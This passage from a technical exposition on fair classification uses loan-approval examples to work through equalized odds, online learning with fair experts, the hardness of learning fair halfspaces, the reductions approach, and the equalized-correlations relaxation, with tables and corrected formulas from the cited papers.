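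Their formula again reduces the problem to one number, τ. In the loan example, 30% of all applicants are men who repay and 40% are women who repay. To bring the true positive rates closer together, the bank approves men whose odds of repaying exceed 0.30/(0.30 + τ) and women whose odds exceed 0.40/(0.40 − τ). With τ = 0.05, the cutoffs are a 46% probability of repaying for men and 53% for women. As τ rises, the gap between the rates shrinks steadily, so the bank only has to find the smallest τ that meets the tolerance.

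Equalized odds usually requires a lottery as well as cutoffs, so it does not reduce to one number in this way. An analysis of how accurately a learner can estimate cutoffs therefore covers only part of the problem. Neither paper gives a minimax rate for both equations together, so Woodworth and colleagues' claim that their procedure is statistically optimal still lacks a matching proof.

### Applicants who arrive in sequence

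So far, training data and new applicants have come from the same population. That is often not true for a lender, whose applicants arrive one after another while the economy changes. *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* (Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2018) studies this case. Gunasekar and Srebro co-wrote both this paper and *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*.

In this setting, the learner has a few given rules, each of which has equal error rates across groups on every possible sequence. For each applicant, it chooses a rule, possibly at random, and then learns the outcome. Its regret is the number of errors it makes beyond those of the best single rule in hindsight, and regret per applicant should shrink to zero. This would be easy if applicants were drawn independently from one population, because the learner could soon identify the best rule and follow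 it.

Blum and colleagues proved that a learner that ignores group membership cannot in general keep regret low and also have equal false negative rates. Put in terms of loans, their construction has one rule that refuses everybody and another that misjudges slightly more than a quarter of applicants, whatever their sex and whether or not they repay. Men and women apply in equal numbers over two years. All the men default in the first year and repay in the second, while half of the women repay in each year.

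In the first year, refusing everybody is wrong about a quarter of applicants, slightly fewer than the screening rule. The learner must mostly refuse, because if everyone defaulted in the second year, that rule would turn out best. In the second year refusing becomes much worse, and the learner has to switch. With 4,000 applicants a year, the results are roughly as follows:

| | Men who repay | Of these, wrongly refused | Women who repay | Of these, wrongly refused |
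|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second year | 2,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Both years | 2,000 | 500 (25%) | 2,000 | 1,250 (62.5%) |

The learner wrongly refuses 62.5% of the women who would repay and 25% of the men who would, although it used only fair rules and half of each group would have repaid overall. The rate is higher for women because more of them would have repaid in the year when refusing everybody was the better policy.

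The theorem also allows a learner to make up to a fraction ε more errors than the best rule. But the proof then guarantees a difference of only 3/8 − 34√ε (the paper prints a plus sign), which is positive only when ε is below about 0.012%. The proof does not rule out that a bank willing to make 1% more errors than the best rule could avoid the conflict.

A learner that uses group membership still has this problem when one group is smaller. In a second construction, an adversary who knows the learner's probabilities sends minority applicants who would repay only when the learner is almost certain to refuse them. The groups' false negative rates can then differ by up to 36 percentage points if the minority is 20% of applicants, and 16 if it is 40%. This sequence is much less natural than the two-year example, since real applicants do not time their applications this way. Blum and colleagues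 leave open whether a learner that sees group membership can succeed when the groups and outcomes are balanced.

In one respect their setting is easier than lending, because the learner also finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

They also found that one criterion, equalized error rates, does survive. It requires only that the learner be wrong equally often in each group, whether by refusing repayers or approving defaulters. If every available rule satisfies this criterion, the learner can preserve it by running a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each group. Multiplicative weights is a standard algorithm that gradually shifts probability towards rules that have made fewer errors. This works because the algorithm makes almost exactly as many errors as the best rule. Algorithms that adapt faster can beat the best rule in one group but not in the other, which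 makes the error rates unequal.

In the two-year example, separate copies would be wrong about roughly 25% of men and 25% of women. The algorithm would begin the second year refusing all men, because that rule had made no mistakes on them. It would stop doing so only after about 670 wrong refusals. It would end up refusing about half of the men who repay but only a quarter of the women who repay, so the learner would satisfy equalized error rates but miss equalized odds by 25 percentage points.

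## Why the exact problem is computationally hard, and what is done instead

Step 2 of the two-step procedure is easy to compute because it chooses only four probabilities. Step 1 is much harder because it searches all of H for the most accurate rule within the fairness limit. For income cutoffs, the bank can try every possibility, since only 1,001 cutoffs lead to different decisions for 1,000 applicants. But linear rules on 20 features can divide the same applicants in as many as 7 × 10⁴¹ ways. Adjusting the weights gradually doesn't help much, because the error rate changes only in jumps.

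This difficulty exists even without the fairness constraint. If A were a coin flip unrelated to everything else, every rule would be fair on the population, and step 1 would amount to finding the most accurate rule in H. For linear rules, also called halfspaces, linear programming can do this quickly if some rule makes no errors. If even the best rule makes some errors, the problem seems to become much harder. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) reports that the best known efficient algorithms are guaranteed to beat random guessing only when the best rule's error rate is below about log(d)/d, where d is the number of features. For 100 features that is roughly 5%, ignoring constants.

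### Why a convex loss does not help

Learners usually avoid this problem by minimizing the hinge loss, which is convex for linear scores. Woodworth and colleagues asked whether that still works with a fairness constraint. Few linear scores can have matching rates across groups at every threshold, so they required only the sign of the score to satisfy equalized odds. In the bank example, the sign determines whether an applicant is approved, with a positive score meaning approval.

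The rates of these decisions jump just as the error rate does, and the scores that meet the condition do not form a convex set, because the average of two fair scores can be unfair. In the guarantor example from *Attainability and Optimality*, suppose X is 1 for applicants with a guarantor and 0 for the rest. A constant score of 2 approves everybody, and the score 2X − 3 approves nobody, so both are fair. Their average, X − 1/2, is unfair because it approves only the applicants with a guarantor, who make up 60% of the men who repay and 20% of the women who repay. An algorithm that reduces the loss step by step can therefore get stuck in one set of fair scores while a better one lies elsewhere.

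### Theorem 3 and the K-XOR assumption

Theorem 3 in Woodworth and colleagues rules out any efficient algorithm for this problem, given an assumption about logical formulas. Let L* be the hinge loss of the best linear score whose sign satisfies equalized odds. The learner must find a predictor f, which may be randomized and need not be linear, such that

hinge loss of f ≤ L* + ε, and the sign of f is α-discriminatory.

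The theorem states that if refuting random K-XOR formulas is hard, solving the exact problem takes exponential time in the worst case for ε < 1/8 and α < 1/8. The proof shows a slightly weaker result, that the time must grow faster than any polynomial in the number of features.

A K-XOR formula is a list of constraints on n unknown yes-or-no values. Each constraint picks K of the values, may reverse some of them, and requires an odd number of the results to be yes. If the constraints are random and numerous, even the best assignment satisfies only about half of them. Refuting random formulas means reliably telling them apart from formulas that have an assignment satisfying, say, 90% of the constraints. If some assignment satisfied every constraint, Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, would find one. When a fixed share of the constraints is violated, the best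 known algorithms need about n^(K/2) constraints. Daniely assumes that for some constants, no efficient algorithm succeeds for every K with n^(c√K log K) constraints, which is far fewer when K is large.

There is good evidence for this assumption, though no proof. Håstad showed that if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can distinguish formulas with a nearly perfect assignment from those whose best assignment satisfies barely more than half of the constraints. But the formulas in that result need not be random. Researchers have also proved that several broad families of algorithms fail on random formulas with fewer than about n^(K/2) constraints.

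From this assumption, Daniely proved that even if some linear rule (a halfspace) is wrong about only 1% of people, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a predictor of any kind that is wrong about 49% or fewer. The proof converts formulas into training samples. A random formula becomes a sample with coin-flip labels, which no predictor can guess, while a formula with a good assignment becomes a sample that some linear rule fits well. A learner that beat guessing on the second kind of sample would therefore distinguish the two kinds of formula.

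### How fairness forces the learner to solve a hard problem

Woodworth and colleagues prove Theorem 3 by showing that an efficient algorithm for fair learning would also learn halfspaces. They start with a hard halfspace problem and make it one group of a larger population. The other group has only two kinds of people, and its error rates are set in advance.

Suppose the people in the hard problem are women, half of whom repay, and the best linear rule h* is wrong about 4% of repayers and 4% of defaulters. The bank knows that such a rule exists but cannot find it. Women make up a share δ = 1/16 of the new population. The men are of two types, plus and minus, which the bank can see. With 1,600 applicants, the numbers are:

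| Applicants | Repay | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Men of the plus type | 720 | 30 |
| Men of the minus type | 30 | 720 |
| Women | 50 | 50 |

Approving the plus men gives the men a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 4%, the same rates that h* has for women. A rule that approves the plus men and applies h* to the women is therefore exactly fair, and it is also linear.

Without the fairness condition, the bank could ignore the differences among women. Giving plus men a score of 1, minus men −1 and every woman 0 produces a hinge loss of only 0.1375. But the fairness condition requires the women's rates to match the men's, so the bank has to approve nearly all the women who repay and few of those who default. To do that, it has to solve the hard problem.

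The proof makes this precise in three steps. Let ℓ* be the error rate of h*, here 0.04.

1. The fair linear rule gives each man a score of 1 or −1, and the proof scales the women's scores to lie between −1 and 1. A man it gets wrong then has a hinge loss of 2, and no woman has more than 2. So L* is at most 2(1 − δ)ℓ* + 2δ, which is 0.2 in the example, and the algorithm must return an f with a hinge loss of at most that plus ε.
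2. The next step converts hinge loss into errors. The bank changes the size of f's scores for men but not their signs. It uses 1 or −1 when the answer fits the man's type and practically 0 when it does not, which never raises the hinge loss. For the 60 men whose outcome does not fit their type, the hinge loss is now exactly 1 more than the error, whichever answer f gives. For the other men the two are equal. Subtracting this excess, (1 − δ)ℓ*, leaves an overall error rate of at most (1 − δ)ℓ* + 2δ + ε.
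3. Men and women repay equally often, and their group rates differ by at most α. The women's error rate is therefore at most α above the men's, and at most (1 − δ)α above the overall rate.

Together these give

error rate for women ≤ (1 − δ)(ℓ* + α) + 2δ + ε.

With δ = 1/16 and both α and ε below 1/8, the terms without ℓ* add up to at most 15/128 + 16/128 + 16/128, so the bound is

(15/16)ℓ* + 47/128.

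In the example, this bound is about 40%. It is below 1/2 whenever ℓ* is less than 17/120, or about 14%. Woodworth and colleagues take ℓ* below 1/10, which keeps the bound at least 1/40 below 1/2 for any number of features. By Daniely's theorem, no efficient algorithm can guarantee such a bound, so no efficient algorithm can solve the fair learning problem.

The construction uses the error rates of h*, which the bank does not know, so the bank can try a grid of possible values and keep the predictor that does best on fresh data. The size of the grid depends on α but not on the number of features.

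The same argument works for thresholds other than 1/8, as long as α + ε is less than 1/2. Daniely's theorem still holds when ℓ* is a very small constant, and δ can be arbitrarily small, so the bound can come arbitrarily close to α + ε. For example, tolerating a gap of 20 points and an excess hinge loss of 0.2 would not make the problem tractable.

### What the theorem does not rule out

Theorem 3 is a worst-case result, meaning that no efficient algorithm can succeed on every population. The hard populations come from an artificial construction, though, and a bank's data may be much easier. The theorem is also about how the computation grows with the number of features, so it has little bearing on a bank that uses three or four.

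The hardness result also concerns a specific target, which is to come close to the best linear score with a fair sign. An efficient algorithm may still find a useful fair rule that falls short of this target. For example, correcting a good score with group thresholds is fast, and so is training under a weaker condition on correlations.

### Other grounds for believing that halfspaces are hard

Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, reached the same conclusion as Daniely by assuming instead that certain problems on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. One such problem is to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest non-zero vector to within a polynomial factor. Tiegel's assumption is weaker in one respect, because it requires only some lattices to be hard, while Daniely's requires typical random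 formulas to be hard. Woodworth and colleagues' reduction uses little from Daniely beyond the conclusion and the bounded features, so Tiegel's theorem could probably replace Daniely's if the proof also cut off extreme feature values.

Learning is easier, though perhaps not easy enough, when the features follow a standard Gaussian distribution. A known algorithm then comes within ε of the best linear rule in time d^(O(1/ε²)), which is polynomial for any fixed ε, but the exponent is on the order of 400 for ε = 0.05. Tiegel showed that, under the lattice assumption, the exponent cannot be much smaller. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extended such results to linear rules without a cutoff term. They assume that learning with errors (LWE), the problem of distinguishing noisy values of a hidden linear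 function from random numbers, takes nearly exponential time. They also proved that auditing is hard if the protected groups are all those that a linear rule can pick out. With two listed groups, an auditor can compute the rates directly.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm, discovered by its AI, for certain structured lattices. For lattices of fixed rank, it takes time n^(O(log n)), only slightly more than polynomial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured versions of LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. Tiegel, Huang and Juba rely on unstructured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no improved attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream systems that use unstructured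 lattices. Lattice assumptions therefore still support the hardness of learning halfspaces.

CIRG also mentions that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. This does not contradict Daniely's assumption, which excludes only polynomial-time algorithms, but it is another reason not to rely on the word "exponential" in Theorem 3. Results of this kind are more likely to contradict Huang and Juba's assumption of nearly exponential time.

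One of Daniely's results needs no unproved assumption. It shows that no efficient algorithm that uses the data only through estimated averages can always beat guessing, even when a nearly perfect linear rule exists. Most known learning methods have a version that uses the data this way.

### Fair classification as a game

Finding the most accurate linear rule is intractable even without a fairness constraint, so it is useful to know how much harder the constraint makes the problem. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* shows that a learner that can solve the unconstrained problem, with different penalties for errors on different people, can also solve the fair version by solving the unconstrained one many times.

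The method is a game between two players. The learner chooses Q, a random mixture of rules from H, and the other player sets penalties for unfairness. For each cell, two constraints limit how far its approval rate may lie above or below the overall rate for people with the same outcome. With two groups and two outcomes there are eight constraints. If v_k is the deviation that constraint k limits, c_k the permitted amount and λ_k the penalty, the learner pays

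L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ λ_k (v_k(Q) − c_k).

The learner tries to minimize this quantity, and the penalty player tries to maximize it using penalties that add up to at most B. In each round, the penalty player raises the penalties on violated constraints, and the learner replies with the single rule that minimizes the quantity under those penalties. The final predictor averages the learner's replies by picking a round at random for each applicant and applying that round's rule. Over the rounds, the players' average choices approach an equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy.

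Each penalty raises or lowers the learner's loss for approving people in one cell, so the learner never has to handle the fairness constraints directly.

### One round with numbers

Suppose H contains only the original rule and the balanced rule from the loan example, which make 180 and 230 errors per 1,000 applicants. Let the permitted deviation be zero and B be 1. The penalties for being too high and too low start out equal and cancel out, so the learner picks the original rule, which makes fewer errors.

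Under that rule, the bank approves 83.6% of all repayers and 21.7% of all defaulters. Women who default are 18.3 points above the rate for defaulters, which is the largest deviation. The penalty player now updates the penalties, using a step size of 5. (The theory calls for much smaller steps, but a large one shows the effect in a single round.) The learner then faces these costs:

| Cell | Deviation in points | Extra cost of approval | Total cost of approval | Cost of refusal |
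|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men who repay | −8.6 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Women who repay | +6.4 | +0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Men who default | −9.2 | −0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Women who default | +18.3 | +1.65 | 2.65 | 0 |

Wrongly approving a woman now counts as 2.65 errors, while wrongly approving a man counts as only 0.17. The original rule's weighted error total rises from 180 to about 237. The balanced rule's total stays at 230 because it wrongly approves women and men at equal rates, so the changes in weight cancel out. The learner therefore switches to the balanced rule.

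After two rounds, the mixture uses each rule half the time, which halves the gap in false positive rates from 27.5 points to 13.75. The balanced rule violates no constraint, so the penalties don't change and the learner keeps choosing it, which reduces the gap to 2.75 points after ten rounds. If the bank allowed a gap of ten points instead, the best mixture would use the original rule for about 36% of applicants and the balanced rule for the rest, with 212 expected errors per 1,000.

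### The guarantee and what it assumes

If the game stops when neither player could gain more than ν, the mixture's error rate is at most 2ν above that of the best fair mixture, and each deviation exceeds its limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B, plus sampling error in both cases. For two groups, the game needs at most 16B² log(9)/ν² rounds. With B = 100 and ν = 0.01, the bounds before sampling error are two percentage points of extra error and about one point of excess deviation, but the game could need up to 3.5 billion rounds. The algorithm checks its progress in every round and can stop much sooner.

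The sampling error still depends on the complexity of H, as it does in Lemma 3. The game therefore replaces only step 1 of the two-step procedure, and a correction on fresh data can still improve fairness.

The guarantee also assumes that the learner finds an optimal rule in every round. For linear rules, this is the intractable problem from the start of the section, so the reduction does not contradict Theorem 3. It shows that enforcing fairness only requires solving this already hard problem a polynomial number of times. Minimizing the hinge loss, by contrast, is easy without a fairness constraint and becomes hard when the sign of the score has to be fair.

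The method in *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (Alabi, 2019) allows the learner to be slightly wrong in each round and also protects the privacy of people in the data. But its polynomial-time guarantees require convex losses and constraints, and neither the error rate nor the group rates of a yes-or-no rule are convex in the rule's weights.

In practice, the learner is an ordinary training method that accepts a weight for each record. The weight is the difference between the costs of approval and refusal, and the label is the decision with the lower cost. In the example, a woman who defaults has a weight of 2.65 and the label "refuse". The experiments in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* used logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees. These methods minimize a smooth substitute for the error rate, so they may miss the rule with the lowest total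 cost. The bank can still measure the mixture's unfairness on the sample directly, but it can't tell whether a more accurate fair mixture exists, because the algorithm's stopping test relies on the same imperfect learner.

The paper's code became part of Fairlearn, a toolkit that also includes ThresholdOptimizer. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias-reduction methods, Fairlearn's version works with any learning method that has the usual "fit" and "predict" functions. The learning method needs no information about the fairness constraint or the protected attribute.

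A bank that does not want a random mixture can use a grid search, which trains one rule for each of many settings of the penalties and keeps the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. For equalized odds with two groups, only two numbers need to vary, because the adjustments for one group determine those for the other. Trying twenty values of each takes 400 training runs. With four groups, six numbers need to vary, and trying twenty values of each would take 64 million runs.

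## Replacing equalized odds with a condition on correlations

The game in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* keeps equalized odds, but it needs many rounds of training, and for linear rules each round can be intractable. Woodworth and colleagues instead weakened the fairness condition until a learner could enforce it efficiently. Their replacement, equalized correlations, is a single equation about a real-valued score R:

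cov(R, A) · var(Y) = cov(R, Y) · cov(Y, A).

The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero if they have no linear association. When women repay more often than men, a score that predicts repayment will usually be higher for women, so we should expect some covariance between R and A. Under equalized correlations, this covariance must equal the amount that repayment accounts for. The best straight-line prediction of R from Y has slope cov(R, Y)/var(Y), and the condition holds when R minus this prediction has zero covariance with A. Constant scores and the perfect predictor R = Y both satisfy the condition.

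### Two gaps that can cancel

With two outcomes and two groups, the equation has a more concrete form. Let Δ_y be the average score of women with outcome y minus the average score of men with that outcome. The covariance of R and A is the average covariance within each outcome plus a part due to differences between the outcomes, and the second part equals cov(R, Y)·cov(Y, A)/var(Y). Equalized correlations therefore requires the first part to be zero, which means

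W₁Δ₁ + W₀Δ₀ = 0, where W_y = P_y0·P_y1 / (P_y0 + P_y1).

Woodworth and colleagues mention but do not develop a stricter condition, which requires R and A to have zero covariance within each outcome. This makes both Δ₁ and Δ₀ zero, so men and women with the same outcome have the same average score. Equalized odds is stricter still, because it requires the whole distribution of scores to match.

For a yes-or-no decision, the average score is just the approval rate, so zero covariance within each outcome is already equalized odds. Equalized correlations only requires the two gaps to cancel. The following rule, which uses the cell counts of the loan example, satisfies it exactly:

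| Applicants | Men approved | Women approved | Gap (women − men) | Weight W_y | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repay | 252 of 300 (84%) | 364 of 400 (91%) | +7 points | 0.171 | +0.012 |
| Default | 76 of 200 (38%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | −18 points | 0.067 | −0.012 |

The rule is 0.18-discriminatory (18 percentage points), and it is worse for men on both outcomes. It refuses a larger share of men than women among those who would repay, and approves a larger share of men than women among those who default. This usually happens when a predictor is less accurate for one group. Equalized odds would give the lender a reason to find better data on that group, but equalized correlations may not detect the difference in accuracy.

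Woodworth and colleagues write that their condition is "generally" weaker than equalized odds. It is always weaker for yes-or-no outcomes, but there are exceptions with three or more outcomes. Suppose a loan's outcome Y is −1 for a loss, 0 for breaking even and 1 for a profit, with losses and profits equally common. Suppose also that the group A is 1 for everyone whose loan does not break even and 0 for everyone else, and that the score is R = Y². Y determines R, so equalized odds holds. But R and A are identical, so their covariance is positive, while cov(R, Y) is zero, so equalized correlations fails.

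### One linear constraint on the weights

The advantage of the new condition appears with linear scores, R = w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂ + …, where the Z's are the features, including A. The covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances, so the condition becomes

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … = 0, where v_j = cov(Z_j, A) − cov(Z_j, Y) · cov(Y, A)/var(Y).

Each v_j measures how strongly one feature is associated with the group after accounting for the outcome. The bank computes these numbers once, before training.

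If two sets of weights satisfy this equation, their average does too. This was not true when the sign of the score had to satisfy equalized odds. Training with a convex loss, such as the hinge or squared loss, therefore remains a convex problem, which standard software solves quickly.

The constraint also avoids the arithmetic problem that made exact equality useless on a sample. The weights can take any value, so the bank can satisfy the equation exactly whether it has 60 or 61 women who repay. The equation removes one degree of freedom, so a non-constant score is still possible whenever the bank has at least two non-redundant features.

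Exact equality on the sample does not guarantee equality on the population. Woodworth and colleagues criticize earlier work for lacking guarantees about learning and discrimination, and say they address both. But their two theorems about equalized correlations assume that the bank knows the population's covariances. For finite samples, they only remark that someone could develop a two-step procedure like the one for equalized odds.

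### Gaussian data, where nothing is lost

Theorem 4 shows that the weaker condition is as good as the original when X, A and Y are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a normal distribution. A and Y must then be continuous quantities, such as an ethnic group's share of a district's population and the amount repaid. Under this assumption, a linear score satisfies equalized correlations if and only if it satisfies equalized odds, and the predictor with the lowest squared loss among all those that satisfy equalized odds is linear.

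The first claim follows from two facts about Gaussian variables. The covariance of R and A given Y is the same for every value of Y, and equals

cov(R, A) − cov(R, Y) · cov(Y, A)/var(Y).

Under equalized correlations, the covariance of R and A given Y is zero. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so R is independent of A given Y, which is equalized odds. The same steps in reverse show that equalized odds implies equalized correlations.

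For the second claim, the proof minimizes the squared loss over all predictors, linear or not, subject only to equalized correlations. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the constraint into a penalty, and the best R for each applicant can then be found separately. It has the form

R = (1 − λ·cov(A, Y)/2) · E[Y | X, A] + (λ·var(Y)/2) · A.

With Gaussian data, the expected outcome E[Y | X, A] is linear in X and A, so R is linear as well. R therefore satisfies equalized odds by the first claim. Every predictor that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equalized correlations here, so none of them can have a lower loss than R.

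Without the Gaussian assumption, a score can satisfy equalized correlations but violate equalized odds. In the income model of *Attainability and Optimality*, the score X − 0.21A satisfies equalized correlations whatever the distribution of the noise, because the calculation uses only variances and covariances. But Tang and Zhang's theorem implies that this score violates equalized odds unless the noise is Gaussian.

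Woodworth and colleagues argue that the relaxation suits linear predictors in general, since linear prediction is characteristic of Gaussian models. This is more an analogy than an argument, because a bank can also fit a linear score to data that are not Gaussian.

### Correcting a linear score after training

Correcting a finished predictor can fail badly under equalized odds. Theorem 5 shows that under equalized correlations, with the squared loss, it loses nothing. Let R̂ be the linear score with the lowest squared loss and no fairness constraint, and let k = cov(Y, A)/var(Y). If all variables have mean zero, the best linear score that satisfies equalized correlations is

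R* = R̂ − α(A − kR̂),

α = [cov(Y, A) − k·cov(R̂, Y)] / [var(A) − 2k·cov(Y, A) + k²·cov(R̂, Y)].

The bank therefore needs only R̂, A and a few covariances, not the individual features.

To see why, write Σ for the covariance matrix of the features (including A), c for the list of their covariances with Y, and v for the list of numbers v_j. The weights of the two scores are

ŵ = Σ⁻¹c and w* = Σ⁻¹(c − αv), with α = (vᵀΣ⁻¹c) / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

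The constraint changes the weights only in the direction Σ⁻¹v, where v is the vector of covariances with A, minus kc. Multiplying the vector of covariances with A by Σ⁻¹ gives a weight of 1 on A and 0 on everything else, and multiplying c by Σ⁻¹ gives the weights of R̂. The change to the score is therefore always a multiple of A − kR̂.

(The formula for α in the main text of the paper has Σ where it should have Σ⁻¹. The appendix has the correct version.)

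The population from Example 1 is a good test because correcting a yes-or-no rule failed completely there. All three variables take the values ±1, with A = 1 for women and X = 1 for applicants with a guarantor. With ε = 0.1, all variances are 1 and the covariances are cov(A, Y) = 0.8, cov(X, Y) = 0.6 and cov(X, A) = 0.48.

1. Ordinary least squares gives R̂ = 0.28X + 0.67A, which relies mostly on sex.
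2. The constraint has v_X = 0.48 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 and v_A = 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. The guarantor has no leftover association with sex, so the constraint reduces to 0.36·w_A = 0.
3. The covariance of R̂ and Y is 0.70, so α = (0.8 − 0.56)/(1 − 1.28 + 0.45), which is about 1.42.
4. The corrected score is R̂ − 1.42(A − 0.8R̂) = 2.14R̂ − 1.42A = 0.6X.

The correction removes sex from the score and leaves the guarantor rule. The misprinted formula would give α = 3.02 and a score of about 0.96X − 0.75A, which breaks the constraint. Satisfying the constraint raises the squared loss from 0.30 to 0.64, compared with 1 for a constant score of zero.

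Approving everyone with a positive corrected score is the same as using a different cutoff for each group on the original score. Women need R̂ above 0.67 and men need R̂ above −0.67, which correspond to repayment probabilities of 83% and 17%. Hardt and colleagues also use a different threshold for each group, but the bank sets those thresholds directly from the error rates. For yes-or-no decisions, that is just as easy and more reliable, since anyone with the data to compute these covariances can also compute the error rates. Theorem 5 is more useful when the outcome is an amount, such as the sum repaid, and there are no error rates to equalize.

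The theorem also requires R̂ to be the unrestricted least-squares score. In Example 2, a limit on the weights made the learner choose a score that used only A. The correction can then produce only multiples of A, and the only one that satisfies the constraint is zero. Learners often limit the weights when data are scarce, so the claim that correction carries "no penalty" applies mainly to learners with plenty of data relative to the number of features.

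### Equal averages, unequal decisions

A learner can satisfy even the stricter condition of equal average scores within each outcome and still make very unequal decisions. Suppose the bank has one feature, X, and 100 people in each cell:

| Applicants | Values of X | Average | Approved if X > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who repay | All 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Men who repay | 20 at 9, 80 at −1 | 1 | 20% |
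| Women who default | All −1 | −1 | 0% |
| Men who default | 20 at −9, 80 at 1 | −1 | 80% |

Men and women with the same outcome have the same average X, so v_X is zero and any multiple of X satisfies equalized correlations. Among linear scores that meet this condition, X/9 has the lowest squared loss. If the bank approves everyone with a positive score, it is right about every woman and wrong about 80% of men. Both error-rate gaps between men and women are 80 percentage points.

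A few men with extreme scores offset many on the wrong side of the cutoff. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) found a milder form of this in two real datasets, Adult and COMPAS, where more than 5% of people had unusually large scores and the classifier gave almost all of them a positive prediction. Such scores can dominate an average, but each counts the same as any other in an approval rate.

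### The covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues

Woodworth and colleagues name one earlier method as the closest to theirs. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, called unequal error rates "disparate mistreatment" and also used a covariance to reduce them. Their covariance involves only people whom the classifier gets wrong. Let d(x) be an applicant's signed distance from the decision boundary, which is positive for approval. To equalize false negative rates, they define

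g = min(0, d(x)) for people who repay, and g = 0 for everyone else,

and require the covariance of A and g to be close to zero. A repayer who is correctly approved contributes nothing, however high the score. A second constraint, with min(0, −d(x)) for people who default, deals with false positives.

Each kind of error has its own constraint, so a gap among repayers cannot cancel out a gap among defaulters. But min(0, d(x)) has a bend, and each constraint subtracts one group's total from the other's, so the problem is no longer convex. Zafar and colleagues solved it with convex-concave programming, a heuristic that repeatedly replaces the non-convex part with a straight-line approximation. It is usually fast but may not find the best solution.

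They tested the method on artificial populations of 10,000 people. In one, ordinary logistic regression was right 80% of the time. Its false positive rates were 33% and 8% in the two groups, and its false negative rates were 26% and 12%, so it made both kinds of error more often in the first group. Constraining one kind of error reduced accuracy only slightly but could widen the other gap. Constraining both brought both gaps close to zero but greatly reduced accuracy. In another population, the classifier favoured one group on both outcomes, and fixing either gap also fixed the other. A single equation such as equalized correlations is much better suited to the second population, because in the first the gaps in approval rates have opposite signs and partly cancel.

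On these populations, the method was as accurate as Hardt and colleagues' correction when both could use the protected attribute. Without the attribute at decision time, accuracy was about five points lower.

The formula as printed has a flaw that the artificial populations did not reveal, because they all had equal numbers of people in each cell. The formula averages g over a whole group, including people for whom g is zero by definition. Suppose a classifier refuses 10% of repayers in each group, always with d(x) = −1. If 80% of women and 60% of men repay, g averages −0.08 for women and −0.06 for men, so the covariance is not zero even though the false negative rates are equal. Computing the covariance among repayers alone fixes this.

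The same group of researchers also proposed a simpler constraint for demographic parity, which limits the covariance between A and the score and, like equalized correlations, is linear. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derives it differently, by replacing the yes-or-no decision with linear bounds. If all scores u lie between −M and M, an approval counts as at most 1 + u/M and at least u/M. To guarantee that approval rates differ by at most Δ, the difference in average scores must then be at most M(Δ − 1) in both directions. For any Δ below 1, this limit is negative, so no score can meet it. In practice, users choose a positive limit, for which the derivation provides no guarantee about approval rates.

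### How relaxed constraints fail on real data

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, examined several such relaxations of demographic parity and equal opportunity. They did not test equalized correlations, but their linear constraint for equal opportunity requires average scores to be equal across groups among people with the positive outcome, which is the condition Δ₁ = 0. Their objections to that constraint also apply to equalized correlations.

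The first is that a linear constraint does not depend on the intercept. Adding a constant to every score changes who gets approved but leaves every covariance unchanged. In the earlier example of scores centred on 600, repaying men and women have equal approval rates at a cutoff of 600 but not at 700, yet both cutoffs satisfy the same covariance constraints.

A second problem is that a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by changing the scores of a few people by a large amount, which hardly affects the approval rates. Lohaus and colleagues showed this on 1,000 training records from the Adult dataset, using a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores people by their similarity to training examples. Tightening the fairness limit reduced the true gap when they forced the model to be simple, but had no effect when they allowed it to be complex. Woodworth and colleagues had recommended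 their condition for linear predictors "especially under kernel transformations", but this experiment suggests that such a condition is least reliable with kernels.

The convex-concave constraint of Zafar and colleagues approximates the true gap more closely, but still loosely. Lohaus and colleagues also studied a method by Wu, Zhang and Wu that bounds the gap from above and below, and gave an example in which no classifier could satisfy both bounds at any tolerance up to 1.13, even though the gap is a difference between two rates and cannot exceed 1.

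They then compared methods on six datasets, repeating each experiment ten times. The table gives some results for equal opportunity on test data. Each entry shows the true gap in percentage points, followed by the relaxed measure that the linear constraint is meant to bring to zero.

| Dataset and model | No constraint | Linear constraint | SearchFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | 26 (0.52) | 22 (0.04) | 1 (0.38) |
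| Adult, RBF kernel | 24 (0.47) | 15 (0.24) | 5 (0.09) |
| COMPAS, RBF kernel | 23 (0.46) | 21 (0.53) | 9 (0.17) |
| Communities and Crime, RBF kernel | 65 (2.19) | 30 (0.78) | 30 (0.73) |

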